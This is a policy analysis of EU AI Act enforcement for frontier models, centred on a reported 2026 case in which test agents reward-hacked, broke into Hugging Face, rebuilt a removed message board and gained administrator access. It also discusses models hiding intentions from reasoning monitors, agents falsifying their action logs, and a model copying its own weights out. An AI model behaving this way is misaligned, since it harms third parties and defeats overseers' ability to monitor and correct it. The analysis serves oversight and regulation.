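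The broad reading is plausible for a model that helps run a company's customer service, but weaker for one that only helps engineers write code. Under Recital 97, the duties for models should not apply when a model is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Most cases that worry safety researchers, such as a model that helps train its successor, could fall inside or outside this exception. A developer might call the work internal research, while a regulator might reply that the company's next product depends on it.

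Articles 2(8) and 55 are easier to reconcile for a model that does later reach the EU market. Article 2(8) can exempt the development work itself, while Article 55 requires the provider to have dealt with risks from that work by the time of release. A stricter reading would apply Article 55 from the start of training, as the Code does. This reading gives more weight to the word "development" and fits the duty to notify the Commission before a model exists. But it leaves Article 2(8) with little effect for the most capable models, so a provider could reasonably challenge it in court.

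OpenAI's research model was being tested and was not meant for release. Even Pistillo thinks that testing before internal deployment arguably falls outside the Act, so the broad reading may not cover this model either. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had meant to keep its test isolated.

The Commission might still be able to act on the incident because of the other models involved. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market in July, Article 2(8) would not exempt tests of it, because the exemption covers only testing before release. The Code also lists serious incidents and near misses involving a "similar model" as grounds for updating a Model Report. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models also had similar abilities and tendencies,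 OpenAI may have had to reconsider its Model Report for GPT-5.6 Sol, even if it had no duty to report the breach itself.

Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how providers should report incidents that occur in tests before release, whether through the Code, new guidance or a separate mechanism. He compares this to aviation, where independent investigators also examine accidents that happen on test flights. The comparison is apt because the most demanding tests often involve the most capable models with the fewest safeguards, so reporting only incidents that occur after release would leave out some of the most useful evidence.

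### When written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Developers use other AI models to scan a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating or unauthorised plans. OpenAI did not do this during the July tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made this assessment after it knew what to look for, so it may overstate how well the monitors would detect an unfamiliar problem.

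OpenAI now requires this monitoring in all training and testing that involves tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A provider that relies on such monitoring makes readable reasoning part of its safety case, the argument that a model's risks are acceptable.

Suppose Dommel, the invented company, tells the AI Office that its monitor catches 95% of dangerous plans in Merel's reasoning. Dommel then trains a new version whose reasoning is harder to follow, and the monitor catches only 60%. The share it misses has risen from 5% to 40%, so if the new version forms as many dangerous plans as the old one, eight times as many will go undetected. Dommel would need other safeguards to compensate for the weaker monitoring, and it would have to update its Model Report before releasing the new version.

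The Code lists reasoning that has become less legible to humans as an example of what a Model Report to the AI Office should cover. The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The text can also be readable but misleading. Küsters cites research in which models under strong training pressure learned to hide their intentions in their reasoning while continuing to cheat. A monitor that finds nothing in such text gives false reassurance. Agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale.

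Küsters also warns about false alarms. Suppose a company has a million runs a day, ten of them dangerous, and its monitor catches nearly all ten but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Staff would get about 1,000 false alarms a day along with the real ones. If each alert took half an hour to check, they would spend about 500 hours a day on false alarms. The company could reduce this work by responding only to the most serious alerts, but it would then miss some early signs.

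He is less convincing when he treats the July breach as evidence that monitoring failed. OpenAI later said that no reasoning monitors were running on those tests. The breach also involved hundreds of agents over several days, so a monitor could have missed most of them and still raised the alarm.

### The objection that the risk is speculative

Sceptics can point out that the July breach did not require a new kind of AI system. Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* describes it as reward hacking, the familiar tendency of AI systems to find the easiest route to a high score. It adds that OpenAI's account will probably create hype around its new model.

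The first point is largely right, and OpenAI also calls the behaviour reward hacking. But a familiar cause can have much more serious effects in a more capable system. These agents broke into another company rather than just cheating at a video game. The suspicion of hype also fits poorly with the evidence. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI admitted its part, and METR found the attack in the agents' own messages and transcripts, although OpenAI supplied them.

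One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the breach "a major warning shot". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes it as a real-world example of the systemic risks the Act was designed to address.

Under the Code's definition, the breach was a partial loss of control. OpenAI failed to direct the agents reliably, since they left their assigned tasks and attacked an unrelated company. After OpenAI removed their message board, they built another. But OpenAI was able to stop the tests once it understood what was happening, and neither OpenAI nor METR reports that the agents tried to prevent this. The delay was the greater weakness, because eleven days passed between the creation of the new message board and the alert that led OpenAI to intervene. By then, agents had gained administrator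 access to one of its research clusters.

The incidents don't show that a model has pursued a lasting goal of its own or permanently escaped human control. Those possibilities remain speculative, and any precise probability a provider assigns to them is mostly a guess. The breach also doesn't establish how often agents would behave this way in ordinary products, because OpenAI had removed protections that customers normally have.

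An independent investigation could reduce some of this uncertainty. METR wants future investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs where possible, and to examine whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, so a provider that waits until a model is ready for sale to start one may not have time to finish it.

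## Protecting the model and reporting serious incidents

Dommel, the invented company, can filter requests to its model Merel only while Merel runs on computers that Dommel controls. Anyone who steals a copy of the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run it on other hardware. Dommel then can't vet the thief, filter their requests or cut off their access, and the thief can train the model to stop refusing requests. Dommel might not notice the theft, because it would still have its own copy.

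Weights are also easy to move. Llama 3.1 405B's 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer it in under two hours. The computing to train such a model would cost about $27 million, at roughly $7 million per 10^25 FLOP.

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a systemic-risk model and its physical infrastructure. Commitment 6 of the Code of Practice explains what that involves.

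### The attackers a provider must keep out

A signatory first sets a Security Goal, which names the attackers its defences should stop. The goal has to reflect what the company's models can do now and what it expects them to do later. Samwald and colleagues require it to cover at least two groups:

- **Outside attackers who don't work for a state.** The Code describes a team comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They have substantial hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company.
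- **Insiders.** These include disgruntled staff, senior managers and industrial spies who have taken a job at the company. They also include AI models with access to sensitive resources, so a model that copies its own weights to an outside server counts as an insider threat. The Code puts accidental leaks in this group too.

The description of the outside attackers closely follows *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND that the Code cites as guidance. The report defines five security levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 individual professionals, and level 3 criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 their top-priority operations. The Code's minimum is therefore roughly level 3.

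The goal must also cover any other attackers the company expects, and the Code leaves the company to say whether these include states. A company could hardly exclude states if it had written, as Anthropic did about Mythos 5, that a capable state might well obtain the model's biological capabilities. But stopping states is much harder than including them in the goal, and RAND thought that reaching level 5 would require help from governments.

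Appendix 4 of the Code groups the security measures by what they protect:

| Group | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Keep attackers out of the company's networks | Strong log-in checks, prompt software updates |
| Protection of unreleased weights | Know where every copy is and prevent unauthorised copying | A register of copies, encryption |
| Access to unreleased weights | Limit which people and programs can reach them | Regular reviews of permissions, limits on outgoing data |
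| Insider threats | Stop staff or models from leaking the weights | Background checks, isolated test environments |
| Security assurance | Check that the other measures work | Outside security reviews, simulated break-ins |

Limits on outgoing data work well because weights are much larger than the text a model produces. If Merel's weights take up 800 gigabytes and Dommel lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the servers, a thief needs 80 days to get them all out. A million answers of 500 tokens each come to about 2 gigabytes, so customers would not notice the limit.

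A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in its Model Report. According to Mondaq, the AI Office's first formal information requests covered protection against physical, human and AI-related risks.

### Once the weights are public

The security commitment ends when a provider publishes a model's weights for download, since no one then needs to steal them. Until then, the provider must protect them as it would any other model's weights, because an early leak would make the model available before the provider had finished testing it.

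The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one openly downloadable model, because a thief could download the better one instead. This may limit how long the commitment lasts for a closed model. If Merel matches the best models when Dommel releases it in October 2027, and open models are about eight months behind, the exemption could apply from around June 2028. The Code doesn't explain how to compare two models with different strengths. A model could be worse than an open rival at most tasks but much better at finding software flaws, and it would be odd to stop protecting it because of its lower overall score.

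Open publication leaves the provider's other duties in place but makes the release decision much harder to correct. If Dommel runs Merel on its own servers and finds a flaw in its filter, it can fix the flaw for every customer that afternoon. If 50,000 people have already downloaded the weights, Dommel cannot effectively withdraw the model. It can only publish a new version and ask them to switch, and those who want to misuse the model will keep the old one.

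Downloaders can also remove the safeguards, often with little computing power. A provider that plans an open release should therefore base its decision mainly on tests of the model without safeguards. Merel, for example, met Dommel's limit for cyber risk only because of its safeguards, so Dommel could justify a controlled release but not an open one.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 55(1)(c), providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. As of July 2025, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

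The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49). It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

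DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. If a cyberattack closes a hospital for a week, the hospital might call the disruption irreversible because it cancelled urgent operations, while the model's provider might disagree because the computers are working again. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on serious incidents, but the draft covers the separate duty that Article 73 places on makers of high-risk systems and explicitly excludes reports under Article 55.

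The definition also refers to AI systems, although Article 55 concerns models. The Code fills this gap by covering harm that resulted, directly or indirectly, from the involvement of a provider's model. Harm caused by a product that another company built on Merel can therefore count, as can an attack by a criminal who used Merel to write the software for it.

The Code also requires signatories to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", which Article 3(49) does not mention. This includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, whether by a person or by the model itself. The addition is sensible, since stolen weights can lead to great harm later even if nobody is hurt at the time. Its legal basis is less certain, because under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. A company might therefore argue that it need not report a breach unless one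 of the four listed harms followed. The AI Office could answer that signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, and that stolen weights or damaged servers are harm to property anyway.

### Deadlines and reports

The deadline for the first report depends on what happened:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
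| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model was involved. They appear to be in calendar days, since the Code specifies "business days" elsewhere. For a provider that has not signed the Code, the Act requires only that it report "without undue delay", but the Commission would probably use the Code's deadlines as a guide.

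The first report gives the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. It also describes the company's response and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company notes in the report anything it does not yet know.

The company must send an updated report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident is resolved once the company has repaired the harm where possible and has assessed and reduced the related systemic risks. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. It also describes related patterns, such as earlier near misses. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

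The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Without that assurance, a company's lawyers would have a strong reason to advise against filing.

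Providers must also look for incidents they did not witness, which under the Code means reviewing police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also make reporting easier by telling users, and companies that build on or modify the model, about any direct channels. This matters most for open models, because the provider cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers. If a recruitment firm finds that its CV sorter has been illegally rejecting women because of a fault in Merel, it should be able to tell Dommel or the AI Office directly. The firm may also have to report under Article 73.

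### Applying the rules to the July breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The closest reporting category for this incident is a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day deadline. No public account describes an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so the two-day deadline for such disruptions probably did not apply.

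The break-in took place on 11–13 July, but the reporting period did not necessarily start then. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible when it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July at the earliest and announced its involvement on 21 July. Its first report was therefore due between 24 and 26 July, depending on when it had good reason to suspect its own agents. If it filed on 26 July and the incident was still unresolved, an update was due by 23 August.

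OpenAI had to report the intrusion to the AI Office and to any national authorities concerned. Hugging Face, the victim, had no duty under Article 55, although other laws may have required it to report the intrusion. OpenAI's duty already applied in July, but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

This analysis assumes that the Act covers the models involved. It may not cover the unreleased research model, but Digital SME Alliance describes GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, as a released product available in Europe. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If only the research model had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting it, even though the damage could have been the same.

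Another weakness is that the reporting deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident. After the breach became public, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. No such deadline could have started before that review. The duty to search for incidents partly addresses this, but the Code does not specify how often a company must check its old logs.

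### Near misses and harm outside the EU

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Suppose a Dommel engineer notices the model Merel copying its own weights to an outside server and cuts the connection after 1% of the file has transferred. The partial copy would be unusable. Dommel might call this a near miss, but the AI Office might call it a breach, because the Code's definition of exfiltration covers unauthorised access to weights as well as their transfer.

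Companies do not have to file an incident report for a near miss alone. The AI Office may still learn of the most worrying ones through updates to the Model Report, but later and in less detail. A simple duty to report them within, say, 30 days would give the Office a better chance of spotting a problem that several companies share.

The text is also unclear about incidents outside the EU. Only the fundamental-rights category mentions EU law, and nothing in the definition limits the other harms to EU territory, but Article 55 concerns systemic risks "at Union level". According to Hardwareluxx, a Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model escapes from a test environment and this affects the EU market. That interpretation would cover an attack on an American company whose service many Europeans use, but perhaps not an attack on a water company in Ohio.

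The better reading is that a provider whose model is on sale in the EU should report both. A model that can disable a water company in Ohio can probably disable one in Rotterdam, and a warning would be of little use to the AI Office if it arrived only after the Rotterdam company had been disabled.

### What companies have reported

On 31 July 2026, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before making them public, according to CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems*. OpenAI would therefore have told them no later than 21 July, within the Code's deadline. But briefing officials does not by itself meet the requirement to file a report with specified contents.

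Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI did report the Hugging Face breach under the Act. TNW says that OpenAI also filed an incident report about its agents' use of a German wiki as a message board, but Euractiv says that it did not. The spokesperson's statement, quoted in Spanish in ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), may explain the disagreement. He said that the Commission was aware of the incident and had received an incident report from OpenAI, but the quotation does not specify which incident the report covered. He also declined to give the report's date.

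In a third case, outside researchers reported that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. A week after the researchers published their findings, the Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation.

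Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. That is plausible, and the text allows a narrow reading. Nobody has shown measurable harm from the wiki case, and a failed attempt to exploit RubyGems could be a near miss. But if the researchers' evidence made a serious breach reasonably likely, the five-day reporting deadline had already passed when the Commission spoke to Euractiv.

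The public does not know whether Anthropic has filed a formal report about its three cases. The Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in these reports, so the Commission may have received more reports than it has confirmed.

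## How the Commission enforces the rules

The AI Office can learn of problems with a model in several ways, including incident reports. Articles 88 to 94 of the Act set out its powers to respond, and Article 101 covers fines. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds detailed rules of procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, that regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers took effect.

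Under Article 88, the Commission alone enforces the chapter on general-purpose models, and it must entrust the work to the AI Office. A national regulator that suspects a problem with a model can ask the Commission to act but can't itself fine the provider.

### How a case begins

The AI Office can look into a provider on its own initiative, since Article 89 gives it a general monitoring role. Companies that build on a model also have a right to complain. Suppose a security firm builds a product on Merel, a model from the invented company Dommel, and finds that customers can easily get around Merel's cyber filter. The firm can send the AI Office the facts and explain which rule it thinks Dommel has broken. As Mondaq notes, such a complaint can give the Office grounds for an inquiry but doesn't settle whether Dommel is liable. If the Commission opens formal proceedings because of the complaint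 and later wants to drop them, it must first hear the firm's views.

According to the European Commission, the AI Office has set up a dedicated channel for these firms and a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with providers. Its general complaint tool covers AI systems that the Office supervises, not models. A hospital attacked by someone using Merel therefore has no dedicated channel for complaining about the model, unless the hospital also builds on Merel.

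The scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to use its powers, but the Commission must inform the AI Board before using them in response.

### Requests for information and evaluations

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that a provider must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. A provider can ask for an extension before the deadline if it gives reasons.

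Under Article 92, the AI Office can also test a model itself after consulting the AI Board. It can do this to judge compliance when the provider's information is not enough, or to investigate the systemic risks of a model classed as having them. It doesn't need to suspect a breach to investigate these risks.

The Commission's decision requesting access to a model must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. According to the European Commission, access can include the source code, the weights, the servers that run the model and everything the provider's own staff can see, but it must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the provider could read the test questions and train the model to pass them.

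The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, including members of the scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically rule out an expert. This helps because few organisations can test the most capable models, but it leaves the Commission to decide how much commercial work is too much. Dommel can object to an expert, but the Commission can end the appointment on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

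### Ordering changes or withdrawal

Article 93, as adopted in 2024, lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its general duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply with such a request.

The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. If the AI Office can't test Merel competently, it may be unable to order Dommel to fix the filter. The article doesn't set this condition for withdrawing Merel, but every measure must be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably expect strong evidence for a withdrawal too.

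Dommel could avoid an order by offering commitments, such as vetting everyone who uses Merel's security functions. The Commission can make these binding and take no further action, but it can reopen any proceedings it has closed if Dommel breaks a commitment.

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on market surveillance of products. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. Before acting, it must normally give the provider at least 10 working days to respond, but in urgent cases it can act first and hear the provider afterwards.

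The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it has opened proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence points at first sight to a breach (a prima facie finding). No court has decided whether this power is valid. A provider could object that Articles 88 to 94 don't mention interim measures and that an implementing act can't create new powers. The Commission could reply that it is only using its power to restrict a model urgently.

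### Fines and the right to reply

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, ignores a request for information or answers it incorrectly, refuses access to a model, or fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

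| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion |

For companies with annual turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is fixed at €15 million, so a small company can face a larger fine relative to its size. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum is 15% of annual turnover. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

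Article 101 as adopted sets the same maximum fine for all four kinds of breach, so Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* appears to be mistaken in giving a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for ignoring an information request or denying access. As Lawfare points out, the Article 101 maximum is lower than the 4% in the GDPR and the 6% in the Digital Services Act.

For a large company, losing access to the EU market could cost more than a fine. A provider that earned a fifth of its €10 billion annual turnover in the EU would lose about €167 million in revenue a month, and its losses would exceed the maximum fine in less than two months.

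Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The provider can see the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, and they may not share its contents with the provider. These limits stop Dommel's engineers from reading how a competitor protects its weights, but Dommel may have to answer evidence that its own staff have seen only in part.

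The Commission has five years from the end of a continuing breach to impose a fine. Each request for information or other step in an investigation restarts the period, up to a total of ten years. If Dommel's breach ended on 4 October 2027 and the Commission sent it a request on 1 March 2030, the Commission could fine it until early March 2035. Further requests could extend the deadline to October 2037, or later if a court case pauses the period. Dommel could challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the EU, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

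### Products made by the model's own provider

The July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office a larger role in supervising products. According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the Office now has exclusive power over systems that come from the model's own provider, such as ChatGPT, or from another company in the provider's group. The Office is also responsible for AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines.

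National authorities keep several kinds of system even when one company makes both parts:

- AI connected with regulated products such as machinery
- AI for critical infrastructure
- certain systems that law-enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions provide
- AI for the administration of justice

If a national authority suspects a breach in a product under the AI Office's supervision, it can ask the Office to assess the matter. The Office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, explain why. An authority examining a high-risk system can also ask the Office for help if it can't get information about the model inside the system. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever information it considers relevant.

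The AI Office can interview people and inspect a company's premises, remotely or on site, for the products it supervises. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Office can recover its costs when it establishes a breach. Articles 91 to 93 as adopted gave the Office no right to enter a provider's offices to investigate a model. In a case about ChatGPT, the Office could therefore send inspectors to examine the product, but it would have to rely on documents and technical access to examine the model. The product and the model are hard to separate when the same engineers work on both, so a company might dispute which one an inspector's questions concerned.

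### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the requests had already gone to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia.

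The Commission sent two sets of requests. In one set, it asked more than 30 companies for summaries of their training content and details of how they comply with EU copyright law. These companies had neither published such a summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The other set covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named its recipients, but Commissioner Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Mätzler adds that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55.

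The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company that knows the rules for AI systems. Under those rules, a provider need not answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a wrong or misleading reply. Mondaq says a provider of a general-purpose model can also be fined for ignoring the request.

After the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Commission officials left open on 31 July whether they would follow up formally, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. The AI Office had found that the documents they voluntarily disclosed were insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises.

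On 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies another set of questions. According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news service Rapporteur, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the Commission had received incident reports but still lacked an overall picture. She also said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

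Each company had received two requests by then and replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. It is unclear whether one of the requests dated from October, because the topics Virkkunen described that month match those of the August requests.

The newest report, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* of 4 December, cites unnamed sources who say that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. In October, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* had prematurely described these requests as an investigation. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings,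 findings of a breach or fines under the rules for general-purpose models.

Any case would first have to deal with the Act's exemption for research and testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, an argument that would rely on Article 55's mention of development. Timing is a second difficulty, because the Hugging Face breach happened in July, before the Commission could fine anyone, and OpenAI would surely argue that a fine can't cover earlier conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case over failures that continued after 2 August, such as an uncorrected risk assessment, or over wrong answers to its questions.

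### Whether the AI Office has enough people

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. Two days later, a Commission official told Soares that the AI safety team, probably the same unit, had 38. The official also said that 34 people worked on regulation and compliance and that the AI Office had 145 staff in all.

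The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's budget for 2027. Even if all of them went to the safety team, it would have 76 people, fewer than the 100 wanted by the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Code of Practice.

The current team can probably handle the routine paperwork. If 12 providers each update one Model Report every six months, the Office receives 24 updates a year, fewer than one per member of the safety team. An investigation takes far more work. An official who spent one minute on each of the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face breach would need about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks. Software can do much of this reading, though METR found it often unreliable. The Office must also examine the replies from more than 30 companies and supervise the products that Article 75 assigns to it.

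The Office gets outside help from a 60-member scientific panel that includes Yoshua Bengio. Virkkunen convened the panel on 9 October to discuss the incidents. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, is the Office's lead scientific adviser and supports its work on testing models. The European Commission has also invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including one contract for evaluating AI agents. Contractors can add skills faster than the Commission can recruit, but the Office still needs staff who can judge whether a contractor's test was sound.

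Until August, the Commission had a more basic problem getting access to models. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*, by May it had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Claude Mythos without agreeing on access, while OpenAI had offered access to one of its models unprompted. A Commission spokesperson's statement in December suggests that the Commission had not yet used its new power to demand access in response to the summer's incidents.

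### Dialogue or early penalties

The AI Office says in a published FAQ that it prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues, which may intensify now that it has formal powers, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law-firm blog. A Commission official told Soares that the Office intends to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Talks save time for a small staff, and engineers can often clear up a technical question faster in a meeting than lawyers can in writing.

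Others want the Commission to be firmer. Before enforcement began, the non-profit SaferAI and other organisations and researchers wrote to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, asking them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the regime's credibility depends on penalties "being used in appropriate circumstances", but did not demand immediate fines. Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. She wanted the Office to concentrate its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks.

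In their November open letter to EU leaders, the Future Society and its co-signatories called for the Commission to follow up its requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about their computing power and test results. Verification matters at least as much as escalation, because the Commission can't safely order a withdrawal based on figures it can't check.

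The first months of enforcement support the case for formal requests. More than 30 companies had stayed out of the informal talks, and OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission but gave it too little information. The Commission received the latest replies only on 24 November, so these facts don't show that it should already have fined anyone.

Pressure from the US government makes the decision harder. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase these tensions. The EU is also seeking a global agreement on AI. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, it hopes that losses for Trump in the November midterm elections will make one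 more likely. That could tempt the Commission to delay a fine that might spoil the talks.

Most of the leading providers are American, so serious enforcement will fall mainly on American companies even if the Commission treats everyone alike. The Commission can best answer the charge of bias by asking European and Asian providers the same questions and publishing its reasons when it acts.

If the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic leave serious doubts, the Commission should open proceedings soon. A quick fine would be riskier, because if the Commission lost its first case after a court interpreted the testing exemption broadly, it would have more difficulty acting against any provider whose models escape during a test. But the Commission can open proceedings, demand access and test the models without deciding on a fine, and the companies would keep their right to reply.

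## The case for keeping these rules while narrowing the rest of the Act

The AI Act contains both the rules for systemic-risk models and a much longer set of rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs or marks exams. In *Let Europeans use AI*, Simon Grimm argues that the EU should keep the rules for the most capable models and ease or remove much of the rest. He wrote while lawmakers were still negotiating the Digital Omnibus on AI, the July 2026 amendment to the Act.

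### Grimm's argument

Grimm imagines a maths teacher who, one weekend in early 2028, builds a tool that gives each of his pupils homework at the right level after a quiz at the end of each week. Grimm built a version in 20 minutes. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes systems that evaluate what people have learned, so the teacher would have to set up a risk management system, check his data and register the tool in an EU database. At a public school, somebody would also have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights.

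Grimm thinks that such rules will apply to more and more small tools as AI makes software easier to build. He also thinks nobody can list the future uses of AI, just as nobody in 1882, when Edison opened his first power station, could have listed the uses of electricity. He expects people and companies to use AI less because working out whether the rules apply takes time and carries legal risk. He would let Europeans experiment and have national governments step in where the harms outweigh the benefits.

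He thinks the systemic-risk rules are worth preserving because they apply only to the most powerful models and address CBRN, cyber and loss-of-control risks (he leaves out harmful manipulation). He also warns that frustration with the Act could lead lawmakers to cut its best parts along with its worst.

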